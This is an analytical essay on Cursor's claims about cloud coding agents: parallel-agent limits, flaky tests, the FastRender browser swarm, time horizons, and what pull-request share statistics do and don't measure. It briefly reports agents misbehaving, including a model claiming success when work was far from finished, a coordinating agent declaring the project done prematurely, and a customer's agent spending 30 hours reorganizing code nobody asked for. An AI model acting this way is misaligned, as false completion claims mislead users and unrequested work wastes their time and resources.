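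Nelle and Robbins wrote in the notice for their talk at Anthropic that local agents stop at one or two tasks, and the same formula suggests why. Most turns with Cursor's fast Composer model took under 30 seconds. If the developer needs another 30 seconds to read the answer and reply, the fan-out is at most 2, however powerful her laptop is.

Nelle describes a much more ambitious morning routine, in which he starts about ten agents. When one finishes, he watches its video, sends a correction or begins the merge, and moves on within 90 to 120 seconds. At two minutes per visit, he can keep ten agents busy only if each works alone for 18 minutes at a time, which is plausible given the half-hour run he demonstrated. But two minutes isn't long enough to read a large diff, and any extra time he spends reading reduces the number of agents he can keep busy.

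Real fan-outs are probably lower than the formula gives, because it assumes that switching between tasks takes no effort and that agents never need help at the same time. In *Entries for March 11, 2026* (2026), a developer of such agents guesses that the average worker will manage one to five agents and lose control of the work beyond that. The guess is weak evidence because it is based on watching colleagues and people online, but it fits Truell and Asif's complaint in April that engineers were still micromanaging their agents.

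Cloud agents therefore reduce the attention each task needs, but attention still limits how many tasks one person can run in parallel. Removing that limit would mean adding the agents' work to the shared code without anyone reading it first, and Cursor's own security measures depend on that review.

### Flaky tests at scale

Truell's warning about flaky tests concerns the same limited attention. Suppose a test fails 2% of the time on correct code. A developer who runs it ten times a day sees a false failure about once every five days, but if her company's agents run it 500 times a day, they get about ten false failures a day. With twenty such tests, about a third of all runs on correct code would fail, because the chance that all twenty pass is only about 67% (0.98^20).

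Truell's claim that such failures interrupt every run is true of a broken environment, because every agent that starts from it has the same fault. But it exaggerates the effect of flaky tests. The agent can partly fix these by rerunning each failed test, so that a false alarm interrupts the run only if it happens twice in a row. The chance of that is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, for one test and about 0.8% for twenty. Of 500 runs a day, false alarms would interrupt about 4, down from about 166.

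Rerunning works this well only if the failures are independent. Tests often fail because a server is slow, and the second attempt may fail for the same reason. A company that overloads its servers with agents will see more of these failures. Rerunning can also hide real bugs, since a bug that appears in 2% of runs produces the same pattern as a flaky test. Cursor's automatic repair doesn't reliably distinguish real bugs from flaky tests. It ignores a test that was already failing before the agent's change, but a flaky test will usually have passed then, so the agent may try to repair correct code.

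The surest remedy is to fix the tests, and agents make that much more worthwhile. If each false alarm wastes ten minutes and a proper repair takes four hours, a developer who sees one false alarm every five working days must wait 120 working days before the repair has saved as much time as it took. She may reasonably never get around to it. A company with ten false alarms a day recovers the time in less than three days.

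## How long agents can work without direction

Truell's forecast assumes that agents can take on larger tasks and work for longer with less direction. Companies usually report how long an agent ran, which is easy to record but a poor guide to what it achieved. One agent might take 20 minutes to fix a bug that would take a skilled developer four hours, while another runs for 30 hours on a job the same developer could finish in two. Judging a long run also requires knowing how long the task would have taken a person, how often somebody stepped in, and whether the result was usable.

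In January 2026, six weeks before Truell's essay, Cursor published an account of its best-known long run, in which agents spent about a week building a web browser with nobody directing them.

### How agents built a browser

Cursor engineer Wilson Lin started the browser, FastRender, as a side project in November 2025. A browser is a huge program, but public standards describe what it must do, and anyone can see whether a page looks right.

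In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin says he first had Opus 4.5 write a plan and repeatedly told it to "keep going". The model lost track of the work and claimed success when it was far from finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely, and a single agent could build a simple browser without support for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. A complete browser would have taken one agent far too long, so Lin tried using many.

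At first all the agents had equal status. They chose tasks from a shared file, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't take the same task. But agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the January announcement, reports that 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three. If each agent needs the lock for 40% of its working time, the group can never work more than 2.5 times as fast as one agent, however many agents it has, because only one can hold the lock at a time.

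Lin then removed the lock and had the system reject any change based on an outdated copy of the file. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still picked small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts of the browser.

Next, Lin gave the agents separate roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided whether to start another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change during a round. Lin then merged the planner into the executor and let it run continuously. The executor now had about ten duties, from exploring the code to merging the results, and it began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself, and declare the project finished too early.

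In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can pass an area such as page layout to a sub-planner, which can divide the area further. Each worker gets one task and its own copy of the code, and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner a report with any concerns, which the planner uses to decide what to do next. Lin also tried an agent that checked and merged the workers' output, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so he removed it and left them to resolve their own conflicts.

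In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), an interview published by Willison, Lin said that about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine. They wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week. At their fastest, they made around 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour. The repository had nearly 30,000 commits in total. Even if all of them came from that week, the average would be about 180 an hour, so the peak can't have lasted long.

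The whole system ran for a week, but the individual tasks were much smaller. During the interview, Lin showed one machine that had spent 46 hours on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. Its agents had finished 232 tasks and were working on 111 more. Long-running agents had to rewrite their notes and summarize their conversations because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

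The system didn't let anyone intervene during a run, and Lin told Willison that he could only stop it. But the week without intervention came after a lot of human direction, because Lin changed the instructions between runs. Under early instructions, agents went deep into rarely used features. They also paid too little attention to speed until Lin asked for it explicitly and enforced time limits. The first version used an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blamed on his own specification.

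### Did the browser work?

FastRender is written in Rust, so it must be compiled into machine code before it can run. Two days after the announcement, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that compiling it produced 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, and Cursor had supplied no build instructions.

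Lin, who introduced himself as Wilson on the programmers' forum Hacker News, replied that the system sometimes left the code incomplete but did converge. He had since added a newer version that fixed the build. Another commenter asked how Cursor had fixed it and who had made the commits. If engineers fixed the build by hand, the agents hadn't produced a working browser unaided.

Lin deliberately allowed some of the breakage. When he required every commit to be correct, a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. He therefore tolerated a small, steady rate of errors and suggested that an agent could regularly clean up a copy for release. That seems a reasonable way to run a swarm, but Cursor appears to have published the code without that cleanup.

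Critics also disputed how much of the browser was new. Truell had described a "from-scratch" rendering engine with its own JavaScript engine, and put the code at more than three million lines. On Hacker News, nindalf pointed out that it used libraries from Servo, an existing browser engine written by people, but exaggerated in calling the project Servo with extra steps. Another commenter found that FastRender used Servo's code mainly to parse HTML and match style rules, and Lin said agents were themselves developing the JavaScript engine, most of the page layout and the code that draws pages. Still, "from scratch" was inaccurate, because an outside library handled two common layout methods.

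The agents had chosen almost all of these libraries, since Lin hadn't told them which to avoid. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine as a stopgap because others hadn't finished the project's own. In a later run, Lin listed the libraries they couldn't use.

Once the build worked, Willison tried the browser. He reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that Google's home page and his own blog were legible and mostly correct, though a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button and a closing quotation mark appeared several times on his blog. He was impressed, and took the glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing engine. JavaScript didn't work yet, and an agent had switched it off. Truell said the browser "kind of works", according to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026), and Nelle told Goldman that he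 wouldn't give up Chrome for it.

Gregory Terzian, a Servo developer who posts as polyglotfacto, found a fault in the FastRender code that decides when the browser redraws a page. The HTML standard treats redrawing as a task like any other, after which the browser must run certain pending jobs. FastRender treated it as an exception, so a page could look right in a screenshot and still behave wrongly. Terzian concluded that unsupervised AI can't write complex software at all, but one project is far too little evidence for that. His narrower recommendation, that experts should design the architecture and review the work at intervals, fits Lin's experience with the first version.

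The number of agents and lines of code also turned out to be a poor measure of what the task required. Annoyed by the publicity, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent and built another browser, which could display HTML and CSS without any third-party Rust libraries. Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) puts it at 20,000 lines, against about 1.6 million for FastRender by then. A person who stayed involved got a working browser with about one-eightieth of the code, though FastRender was attempting much more.

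Cursor's other experiments that month were less famous but closer to ordinary work. In one, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's interface from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automated tests but still needed careful review. In a smaller project, a long-running agent made video rendering 25 times faster in an upcoming product. Cursor merged that code, which makes the project the better evidence of useful autonomous work.

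### Long runs by Cursor's customers

Cursor started offering long-running agents to customers on February 12, according to its *Long-running Agents in Research Preview*. Nelle told Latent Space that the product corresponded to one worker from the browser project, without the swarm. It wouldn't start until the user had approved a plan. Some runs had lasted three days with no human involved, but he advised spending a few hours beforehand explaining what was wanted, which is also a form of direction.

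Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* reports that long-running agents produced much larger pull requests than ordinary agents, and that developers merged them at a similar rate. This is fairly good evidence for Truell's premise, because it concerns usable work as well as running time. But Cursor gave no figures, and a larger pull request can also mean the agent wrote more code than the task needed.

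Cursor's *Share your experience with Long-running Agents* listed successful projects that had taken 25 to 36 hours, including a mobile app and a chat platform, and invited users to describe their own. Several described less productive runs. For one user who wanted link previews, the agent made 99 commits in three hours, 96 of them for odd cases such as unusual punctuation in web addresses, and the feature still didn't fully work. Another user's agent did seven useful hours of work on a fitness app, then spent more than 30 hours reorganizing code without being asked. A third user's agent confirmed about 70 times that it had completed the first stage of its plan.

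These reports on an early version show that a run can last longer because the agent fails to stop, but like the forum complaints about setup, they can't show how often runs went wrong. The user with the fitness app later gave an agent a smaller task with a three-hour limit. The result was about as good as Claude Code's but took much longer.

### Long runs in mathematics

Cursor soon tried the browser system on mathematics. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) had published ten questions from their own research as a test for AI. gu-log's *A Coding AI Just Solved a University Math Problem?* (2026) reports that Cursor's agents worked on the sixth question for four days without hints and found a stronger result than the official solution. Truell suggested that Cursor's way of coordinating agents might generalize beyond programming.

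Running time depends heavily on how many approaches a system tries and how often it checks its work, so the four days don't measure the problem's difficulty. In a second round of First Proof, the most successful system worked on some problems for 23 hours and cost $3,186 to run, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered in a fraction of the time for $117 and solved several problems.

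A later project gives much stronger evidence of sustained work. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Claude worked largely autonomously for eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote none of the mathematics. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. Lean can check them, so nobody has to read them all to know the proof is correct.

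### Task size and the 50% time horizon

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task would take a skilled person, then tests whether an agent can do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled person eight hours, even if the agent needs only 30 minutes.

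To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the curve is

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)
```

Here t is the time a person would need, h is the horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of eight hours and k equal to 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. A company that wants 80% reliability would need to give this agent two-hour tasks.

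Osmani reports in *Long-running Agents* that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. He calculated that at this rate agents would complete day-long tasks by 2028 and year-long tasks by 2034. The 2028 forecast was too cautious, since by late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

A system can also complete projects far beyond its horizon by dividing them up, if it can tell which parts have failed. Suppose a 40-hour project consists of 20 two-hour tasks, and the agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right. It has only about a 1% chance (0.8^20) of getting all 20 right on the first attempt. If a test catches every failure and the agent gets up to four independent attempts at each task, the chance rises to about 97%. But if the test misses half of the wrong results, the chance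 is only about 9%, because the agent moves on with mistakes it hasn't noticed.

This helps explain why the longest successful runs come from work that a computer can check. Lean catches any invalid step in a proof. For FastRender, Lin gave the agents the web standards and reference images to compare with their own pages, and the Rust compiler caught many other errors. These checks were enough for the agents to produce a recognizable browser, but not one that followed every standard.

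A horizon measured on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring may be too optimistic for a company's codebase, which usually has weaker checks. In the earlier export example, no test covered the company's import program, so an agent working alone would have treated the task as finished. If the import was broken, the agent might have built several more changes on the mistake. The customer whose agent reorganized the fitness app had a similar problem, because tests can show whether reorganized code still works but not whether anyone wanted the change.

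The time a task takes also depends on the person doing it. A bug might take a newcomer eight hours to fix and the code's maintainer one, because she already knows where to look. An agent that fixes the bug has completed an eight-hour task, measured by the newcomer's time, but it has saved the maintainer an hour, minus the time she spends explaining the bug and checking the fix.

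## What the 35% figure and Cursor's other statistics measure

Truell's best-known number avoids the problem of judging how long a task would take a person. It counts pull requests, which software companies record anyway. The cloud-agent share is the percentage of merged pull requests that cloud agents created:

```
                      merged pull requests created by cloud agents
cloud-agent share  =  --------------------------------------------
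                                all merged pull requests
```

Both counts come from Cursor's own code. The chart Ma published in May covers the company's monorepo, a single repository that holds many related programs. Each point on Hogan and Saripalli's chart shows the share over the preceding seven days. The February figures refer more loosely to the pull requests Cursor merges, which may include some from smaller repositories.

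The 35% figure leaves out pull requests that nobody merged. Suppose agents open 100 pull requests and Cursor merges 35 of them, while developers open 65 of their own and merge them all. The agents' share is 35%, the same as if they had opened only 35 and Cursor had merged every one. Cursor's developers also like to give one prompt to several models and keep the best result. Nelle started five at once while talking to Latent Space. Normally at most one of the five would end in a merged pull request, and the other four wouldn't affect the share.

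### What "created by" leaves to people

Nelle and Robbins wrote that agents "operating autonomously" had created these pull requests. But a person has usually decided what to build, sometimes in detail. When Cursor had an agent add source links to its plugin store, somebody had already designed much of the feature. The instructions, about 90 words long, included an icon and specified which file each kind of component should link to, how to construct the address and which plugin to test with.

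People also correct the agents' work. Nelle told Latent Space that the first video often wasn't perfect, and that two or three follow-up messages might get a change ready to merge. The result is still one pull request from a cloud agent, as it presumably is when the developer takes over the agent's desktop and finishes the code by hand.

Nelle and Robbins describe the developer's remaining role as "setting direction and deciding what ships", but that decision doesn't always involve reading the code. John Gilhuly, a field engineering director at Cursor, estimated that 30 to 40% of pull requests in Cursor's ecosystem merge without human review, according to Arize. The cloud-agent share doesn't distinguish between reviewed and unreviewed pull requests.

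Some pull requests may not start with a person, because Cloud Doctor, the automation that repairs the agents' environment, can open its own. If Cursor counts these pull requests, part of the growth in the share comes from agents maintaining the machines they work on. Cursor hasn't said how large that part is.

### Why AI can write all the code while the share is 35%

Truell's essay also contains a much higher figure that is easy to confuse with the 35%. Wallstreetcn reports that agents wrote nearly 100% of the code among developers who had adopted the new way of working. Both figures can be true because the 35% covers only cloud agents, and synchronous agents write code too. For example, if cloud agents produce 35 of the 100 pull requests a team merges in a week, and agents on the developers' laptops produce the other 65, AI wrote 100% of the code and the cloud-agent share is 35%.

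The remaining 65% at Cursor therefore combines local agents' work, Tab completions and ordinary typing in unknown proportions, so it doesn't measure handwritten code. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' activity on GitHub from outside the company, has the same problem. Cursor's cloud agents sign their work, but changes a developer makes with an agent in the editor appear under the developer's name.

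gu-log took the 35% to mean that AI had produced a third of Cursor's production code entirely by itself, including defining the tasks. That confuses pull requests with code, and it overlooks the people who wrote the prompts. Hogan and Saripalli make part of the same mistake about their own company. They report that cloud agents write more than half of merged pull requests, and end by saying that agents author "a majority of the code we ship". This may well be true, but it doesn't follow.

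### From one in ten to more than half

Cursor has published the share several times. Plushcap's *Cursor Blog* supplies the dates of the May and July posts.

| Date | Cloud-agent share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 10% | Hogan and Saripalli |
| February 24, 2026 | more than 30% | Nelle and Robbins |
| Late February 2026 | 35% | Truell's essay, in Wallstreetcn |
| May 21, 2026 | more than 40% | Ma |
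| July 30, 2026 | more than half | Hogan and Saripalli |

The two February figures probably describe the same level. A daily.dev summary of CNBC's report on the February 24 launch already puts the share at about 35%, so "more than 30%" seems to have been a cautious wording of that figure. For July, Daily News' *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated* attributes the 56% figure to Cursor, but the company's own post says only "more than half". Cursor reported other statistics when it announced a new product called Projects in September, but it didn't update the share.

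By these figures, the share rose about 25 percentage points between December and late February, perhaps as few as 5 in the next three months, and then faster again. The slowdown may not be real, since "more than 40%" could mean 41% or 48%. The jump before February is harder to dismiss, but it coincided with better models, with giving agents their own computers, and with Hogan and Saripalli's work to make Cursor's code easier for agents to run, so we can't separate their effects using the share alone.

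The share also can't show whether cloud agents replaced other work or added to it. Suppose Cursor merged 100 pull requests a day in December, 10 of them from cloud agents, and the cloud agents' share rose to 56% in July. If the total was still 100, other pull requests fell from 90 to 44, and cloud agents replaced about half of the old work. If other pull requests stayed at 90, cloud agents produced about 115, and the total roughly doubled without their replacing any of the old work.

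Cursor's posts give percentages without totals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the agents' work adds to what developers would have done anyway and how much replaces it. Nelle's colleague told Latent Space that she was busier than ever, using more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and getting more done. That suggests that much of the agents' work was additional, at least in her case.

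### Why a share of pull requests isn't a share of work

Pull requests range from typo fixes to replacements of whole payment systems, so the agents' share of pull requests can differ greatly from their share of the code. Suppose Cursor merges 100 pull requests, 35 of them from cloud agents. If the agents' pull requests average 40 lines and the others average 200, the agents wrote 1,400 of 14,400 lines, or about 10%. If the agents' average 300 lines and the others 100, the agents wrote 10,500 of 17,000 lines, or about 62%.

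In general, if s is the cloud-agent share and r is the average length of an agent's pull request divided by the average length of the others, then

```
share of lines = s × r / (s × r + 1 - s)
```

With s at 35%, the agents account for half of the lines only when r is about 1.9. Nelle said that Cursor used to give cloud agents "little copy changes" (small edits to wording), and that people gave them new features once the agents could run the software. If so, r may have risen, and the agents' share of the code may have grown faster than their share of pull requests. The median pull request among Cursor's users in general also more than doubled in size after the first week of January 2026, according to the index on Cursor's Insights Lab page.

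How people divide up their work also affects the count. *Introducing Projects* (Robbins and Lindh) describes migrations at Cursor, such as moving all of the company's code to a new styling system, that took a few hundred pull requests each. Suppose that in an ordinary week cloud agents account for 350 of 1,000 merged pull requests. If they also carry out a migration in 300 small pull requests, they account for 650 of 1,300, and their share rises from 35% to 50%. If they submitted the migration as a single pull request, the share would barely change. Splitting the work is sensible because a reviewer can check small pieces and undo one without losing the rest, so the share can rise this way even if nobody is trying to inflate it.

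The same caution applies to the results Robbins and Lindh report for Projects, in which one agent coordinates many others over months. New users at Cursor merge 30% more pull requests, and those who mainly use Projects merge six times as many. But the people who rely on Projects chose to, and someone with a large migration to finish has good reason to choose it, so the sixfold difference probably reflects the kind of work they do as well as the tool.

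Lines of code aren't a good measure of work either. A developer may spend two days finding a bug, then fix it by changing one character. An agent can write a thousand lines where a hundred would do, as comparing FastRender with the much smaller one-person browser suggests.

Commit counts are an even worse measure. In March 2026 Truell announced that cloud agents had produced more than a million commits in two weeks, which gu-log's *Cursor CEO* (2026) calculates as over 70,000 a day. This number covers Cursor's customers and includes commits that may never have reached shared code. Agents also differ in how often they commit. The one that added links to the plugin store combined its changes into a single commit, while the customer's agent that struggled with link previews made 99. At those rates, a million commits could be a million changes or about 10,000.

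### Tab users and agent users

Truell's other main statistic, the change from 2.5 Tab users per agent user to two agent users per Tab user, compares overlapping groups, because a developer can use both tools. For every 100 Tab users in February there were 200 agent users, so the total was between 200 people, if every Tab user also used agents, and 300, if none did. Agent users therefore made up between two thirds and all of the people who used either tool. In March 2025, when there were 250 Tab users for every 100 agent users, the share was between 29% and 40%, so agent users went from a minority to a clear majority whatever the overlap.

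The figures also support Truell's remark that many people no longer pressed the Tab key. At most 100 of those 200 to 300 people used Tab in February, so at least half didn't. But this result depends on what Cursor counts as a user. Someone who started one agent in a month may count the same as someone who ran ten every day.

Over the same year, gu-log reports, agent usage grew 15-fold. It's tempting to combine this with the user ratio to find out how much more each person used agents, but that requires knowing what happened to the number of Tab users. In March 2025 there were 0.4 agent users per Tab user, and in February 2026 there were 2, five times as many. If the number of Tab users stayed constant, the number of agent users therefore grew fivefold, and usage per agent user grew threefold, since 5 × 3 = 15. Other assumptions give quite different results:

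| Tab users | Agent users | Usage per agent user |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 2.5 times as many | 6 times as much |
| Unchanged | 5 times as many | 3 times as much |
| Doubled | 10 times as many | 1.5 times as much |

gu-log illustrates the change with the middle case, using invented numbers in which 2.5 million Tab users stay put while agent users go from one million to five million. Cursor was growing quickly, so the number of Tab users may have risen even as Tab lost ground. In that case most of the 15-fold growth came from new agent users, and the change in each person's habits was smaller than the headline suggests.

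"Usage" could also mean several things. If it means tokens, running five models on one prompt counts about five times as much as running one, although the developer wants only one result. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that 90% of the tokens Cursor uses are input, mostly existing code that the model reads. An agent that searches a large repository before changing two lines would therefore count as a heavy user.

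### How much direction a pull request takes

Cursor's Insights Lab offers some evidence about how independently cloud agents work for its customers. Its data cover conversations with cloud agents in June 2026, apparently only those that people started. About a third of conversations with one turn (a single user instruction) led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more turns. Users merged 67% of the pull requests from the shortest conversations and 59% of those from the longest.

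Multiplying the two rates shows how often a conversation ended in merged code. The result is about 22% for single-turn conversations (0.33 × 0.67) and at least 47% for the longest (0.80 × 0.59). Cursor presents this under the heading "A few more turns go a long way", which suggests that sending more messages causes success. More messages surely do help in some cases, since a correction can rescue a change that would otherwise fail. But people also give up on conversations that go badly, and many short ones, such as a request to explain a security flaw, were never meant to produce code.

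The longer conversations also require more human attention for each merged pull request. A hundred single-turn conversations take 100 instructions and yield about 22 merged pull requests, while a hundred 12-turn conversations take 1,200 instructions and yield about 47, or roughly 4 per 100 instructions. The long conversations may well have involved harder and more valuable tasks, which could justify the extra instructions, but they depended on a person far more than the phrase "operating autonomously" implies.

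Cursor doesn't report how common such heavily directed conversations are, so the number of merged pull requests that come from them is unknown. Suppose that of 100 conversations, 70 had one turn and 30 had 12. The short ones would produce about 16 merged pull requests and the long ones about 14. Nearly half of the agents' merged pull requests would then have needed a dozen instructions, and that work would closely resemble Truell's second era, except that the agents run in a data center. If only 5 of the 100 conversations were long, they would produce about 2 merged pull requests, and the short ones would produce about 21.

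Merge rates measured outside Cursor are a little higher. People merged 72.7% of the 858,450 public pull requests that Amplifying counted from Cursor's cloud agents between late August and mid-October 2026. Public repositories include many personal projects, where the person who starts the agent can merge its work without asking anyone, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the agents had improved since June.

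### A small group of heavy users

An average can triple without most people changing what they do. If everyone starts at the same level, the average triples when one user in ten uses agents 21 times as much and the rest don't change. Cursor's usage is almost that uneven. According to Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption*, the top 10% of users accounted for nearly two thirds of all tokens over four weeks. The average person in that group used about 17 times as many tokens as the average person outside it.

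The code that people produce is similarly concentrated. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that the top 1% of Cursor users generate 30,000 to 40,000 lines a week, about as much as 45 median developers. It suggests that they could be adding business value, starting new projects, avoiding existing libraries, or just using up tokens to climb a leaderboard, but the data can't distinguish these possibilities.

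Hollick found that heavy users differed most clearly from ordinary users in running agents in parallel, which is central to Truell's argument. Among the most engaged users, 86.6% had started an agent while another was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the 50th and 90th percentiles. The figures were 40.4% and 3.1% for starting an agent while at least two others were running.

These percentages may make parallel work look more common than it is. They cover 28 days and seem to include anyone who did it even once in that time. The comparison group is also above the median, so the bottom half of users probably do it even less. Given both points, 3.1% is very small. Most of Cursor's customers work very differently from Nelle, who routinely starts ten agents in the morning.

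The gap between the groups is partly a result of how Cursor defines them. It sorts users by how many tokens they consume, and running three agents at once uses a lot of tokens, which helps put a person in the top group. Hollick suggests that today's heaviest users may show how everyone else will work later. That is possible, and other people did eventually follow the early users of agents. But some people run many agents because their work divides easily into separate tasks that a computer can test, and better agents won't give everyone else that kind of work.

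### What Cursor can show by using its own product

Cursor's use of its own product shows that cloud agents can produce a large part of the changes to a big commercial codebase, which was far from obvious in early 2025. The company also has a strong reason not to merge bad code just to improve a statistic, since its customers would run into the bugs. Because it has tracked much the same codebase since December, the rise from 10% to more than half is better evidence of change than a comparison between two companies would be.

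The 35% figure can't show that the same will happen at other companies, since few can repair their own agents as Cursor can. Latent Space's interviewer also called Cursor a "token rich place", where staff get used to running as many agents as they like. A business that has to budget thousands of dollars a month for each developer will be choosier about which tasks it gives to agents.

Cursor's design choices also raise the number. During internal testing, the web version had a panel for viewing and editing files. Cursor removed it, Nelle said, partly because people without it would "naturally leave more to the agent". A developer who wants to change one word now has to ask an agent to do it or open the code somewhere else. The share therefore reflects what the product allows as well as what developers would choose, though Cursor may be right that removing the panel teaches better habits.

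An internal share like the 35% figure also cannot show how much more Cursor gets done because of cloud agents, since there is no similar company without them to compare it to. That would take a comparison like the University of Chicago's, reported by Fortune (2025), which found that teams using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests than nonusers. Cursor could make its figure much more informative by also publishing the total number of merged pull requests per developer, how many instructions each pull request took, and whether a person or an automation started it.

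## Adoption outside Cursor and the one-year forecast

Outside figures are often used to support three increasingly strong claims: that most developers use agents, that agents write most code, and that cloud agents working unattended will do most of the work, as Truell forecasts. A developer who asks an agent in her editor for one small fix a week counts as an agent user, even if she types the rest of her code herself. Another may have agents write all her code but never start one in the cloud.

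### Most developers use agents

The evidence for widespread use is strong. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* reports on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026, in which 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains makes code editors and sells its own agents, but it set quotas by region and weighted the answers to correct for respondents' familiarity with its products.

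Records of actual use give a somewhat lower figure. Jellyfish, which analyzes software companies' engineering data, found that 74% of engineers at the median company used AI coding tools in July. That includes any AI coding tool, so the share using agents may be lower. The data could also miss tools that engineers use without their employer's knowledge. Either way, most developers use AI to code, and probably most use agents.

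JetBrains counted local and cloud agents together, so the 90% doesn't measure how many developers use cloud agents. The most popular product was Claude Code, which developers often run in a terminal on their own machines. Its share of developers rose from 18% in January to 39%, and the share using OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% to 16%. GitHub Copilot's share fell from 29% a year earlier to 21%.

The share of developers using Cursor fell from 18% to 12%, with the biggest drop in China. Some of the drop may come from comparing two surveys, since the January figures are probably from a separate JetBrains survey with its own weighting. The company's annualized revenue still roughly doubled between February and June, to about $4 billion, according to Amplifying. A developer who leaves Cursor for another company's cloud agents also fits Truell's thesis. But only about one developer in eight uses Cursor,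 so its customers aren't a reliable guide to the whole profession.

### Do agents write most code?

The broadest count comes from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), published on October 28. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), more than 40% of September's pull requests began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March.

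Agents also appear to have added more work than they replaced. If 110 million was 40% of the total, there were about 275 million pull requests in September, 165 million of them without a detected agent. The same calculation for March gives about 108 million in total and 90 million without a detected agent. Pull requests in this second group therefore nearly doubled, although some probably came from agents that GitHub didn't detect.

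GitHub's figure covers agents running anywhere, including on a laptop. Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that it doesn't measure lines of code. The figure also gives heavy weight to the projects that use agents most. Among repositories created during the year, those with an agent settings file averaged eight times as many commits as the others. A few enthusiasts can therefore raise the platform's share substantially while most companies change slowly.

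Jellyfish's data suggest that AI still writes a minority of the code at the typical company. In July, AI had assisted with 28% of the lines added at the median company, only one percentage point more than in Jellyfish's April edition. But in the February edition, Jellyfish reported that 64% of companies "generate most code with AI". If that were true, the median would be above 50%. Jellyfish probably changed its method between editions, and I wouldn't put much weight on either number alone.

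Undisclosed agent work makes all such counts uncertain. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined pull requests for the code that sets up servers and networks. It attributed 27,842 to "silent" agents, whose involvement nobody had disclosed, and 10,779 to disclosed ones. A count that relied on disclosure would have found 28% of these agent pull requests.

Weaker evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond infrastructure code. In August, hrbrmstr (2026) quoted an analysis that sorted GitHub pull requests into eight groups by vocabulary. One group, full of words that users of coding agents would recognize, first appeared in 2026 and made up 45% of the previous month's pull requests attributed to people. This doesn't show that agents wrote 45% of the code, because developers can write the code themselves and have an agent write only the description.

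Agents may therefore already write most code across the profession, but none of these sources establishes it.

### Why public counts disagree

Outsiders can also count agents' pull requests by looking for signatures and other marks in public repositories. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) did this for a million open-source repositories and found that agents' share rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

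Amplifying's later figures are higher but vary a lot with the date. In its samples of recent public pull requests, the share with an agent's mark was 32.5% in late September, 21% at the end of October and 17.8% at the end of November. Its count for the whole of October, across 32 programming languages, was 30.1%, so the falling sample figures may not reflect a real decline.

The samples are probably too small to show a trend. The November sample contained 1,990 pull requests from two moments. GitHub's public repositories receive roughly a million a day, so it covered about three minutes of activity, and one busy bot could change the result. The larger counts can be noisy too. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* warns that some estimates can swing by 30 to 40% from one run to the next.

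Sometimes the marks that identify an agent's pull requests disappear. In late October, Amplifying counted 23,134 pull requests a week from Google's agent Jules and 12,025 from GitHub's Copilot agent. A month later it counted 9 from Jules and 170 from Copilot. Amplifying probably stopped recognizing the agents' work, since two competing products are unlikely to have lost nearly all their users in the same month. In its commentary, however, Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real.

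Public repositories are also only a small part of GitHub, and most commercial software is in private ones. A million public pull requests a day is about 30 million a month, roughly a ninth of the total implied by GitHub's September figures.

### How many agent pull requests get merged

Cursor's 35% is the agents' share of merged pull requests, while GitHub's 40% is their share of pull requests started. The difference matters if people reject agents' work more often than each other's. For example, if agents opened 40 of 100 pull requests, and people merged 61% of those and 80% of the other 60, agents would account for about 34% of merged pull requests.

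The 61% in this example is a real merge rate from a demanding setting, repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) collected 11,048 agent pull requests that had been merged or rejected in such repositories. People had merged 6,774 of them.

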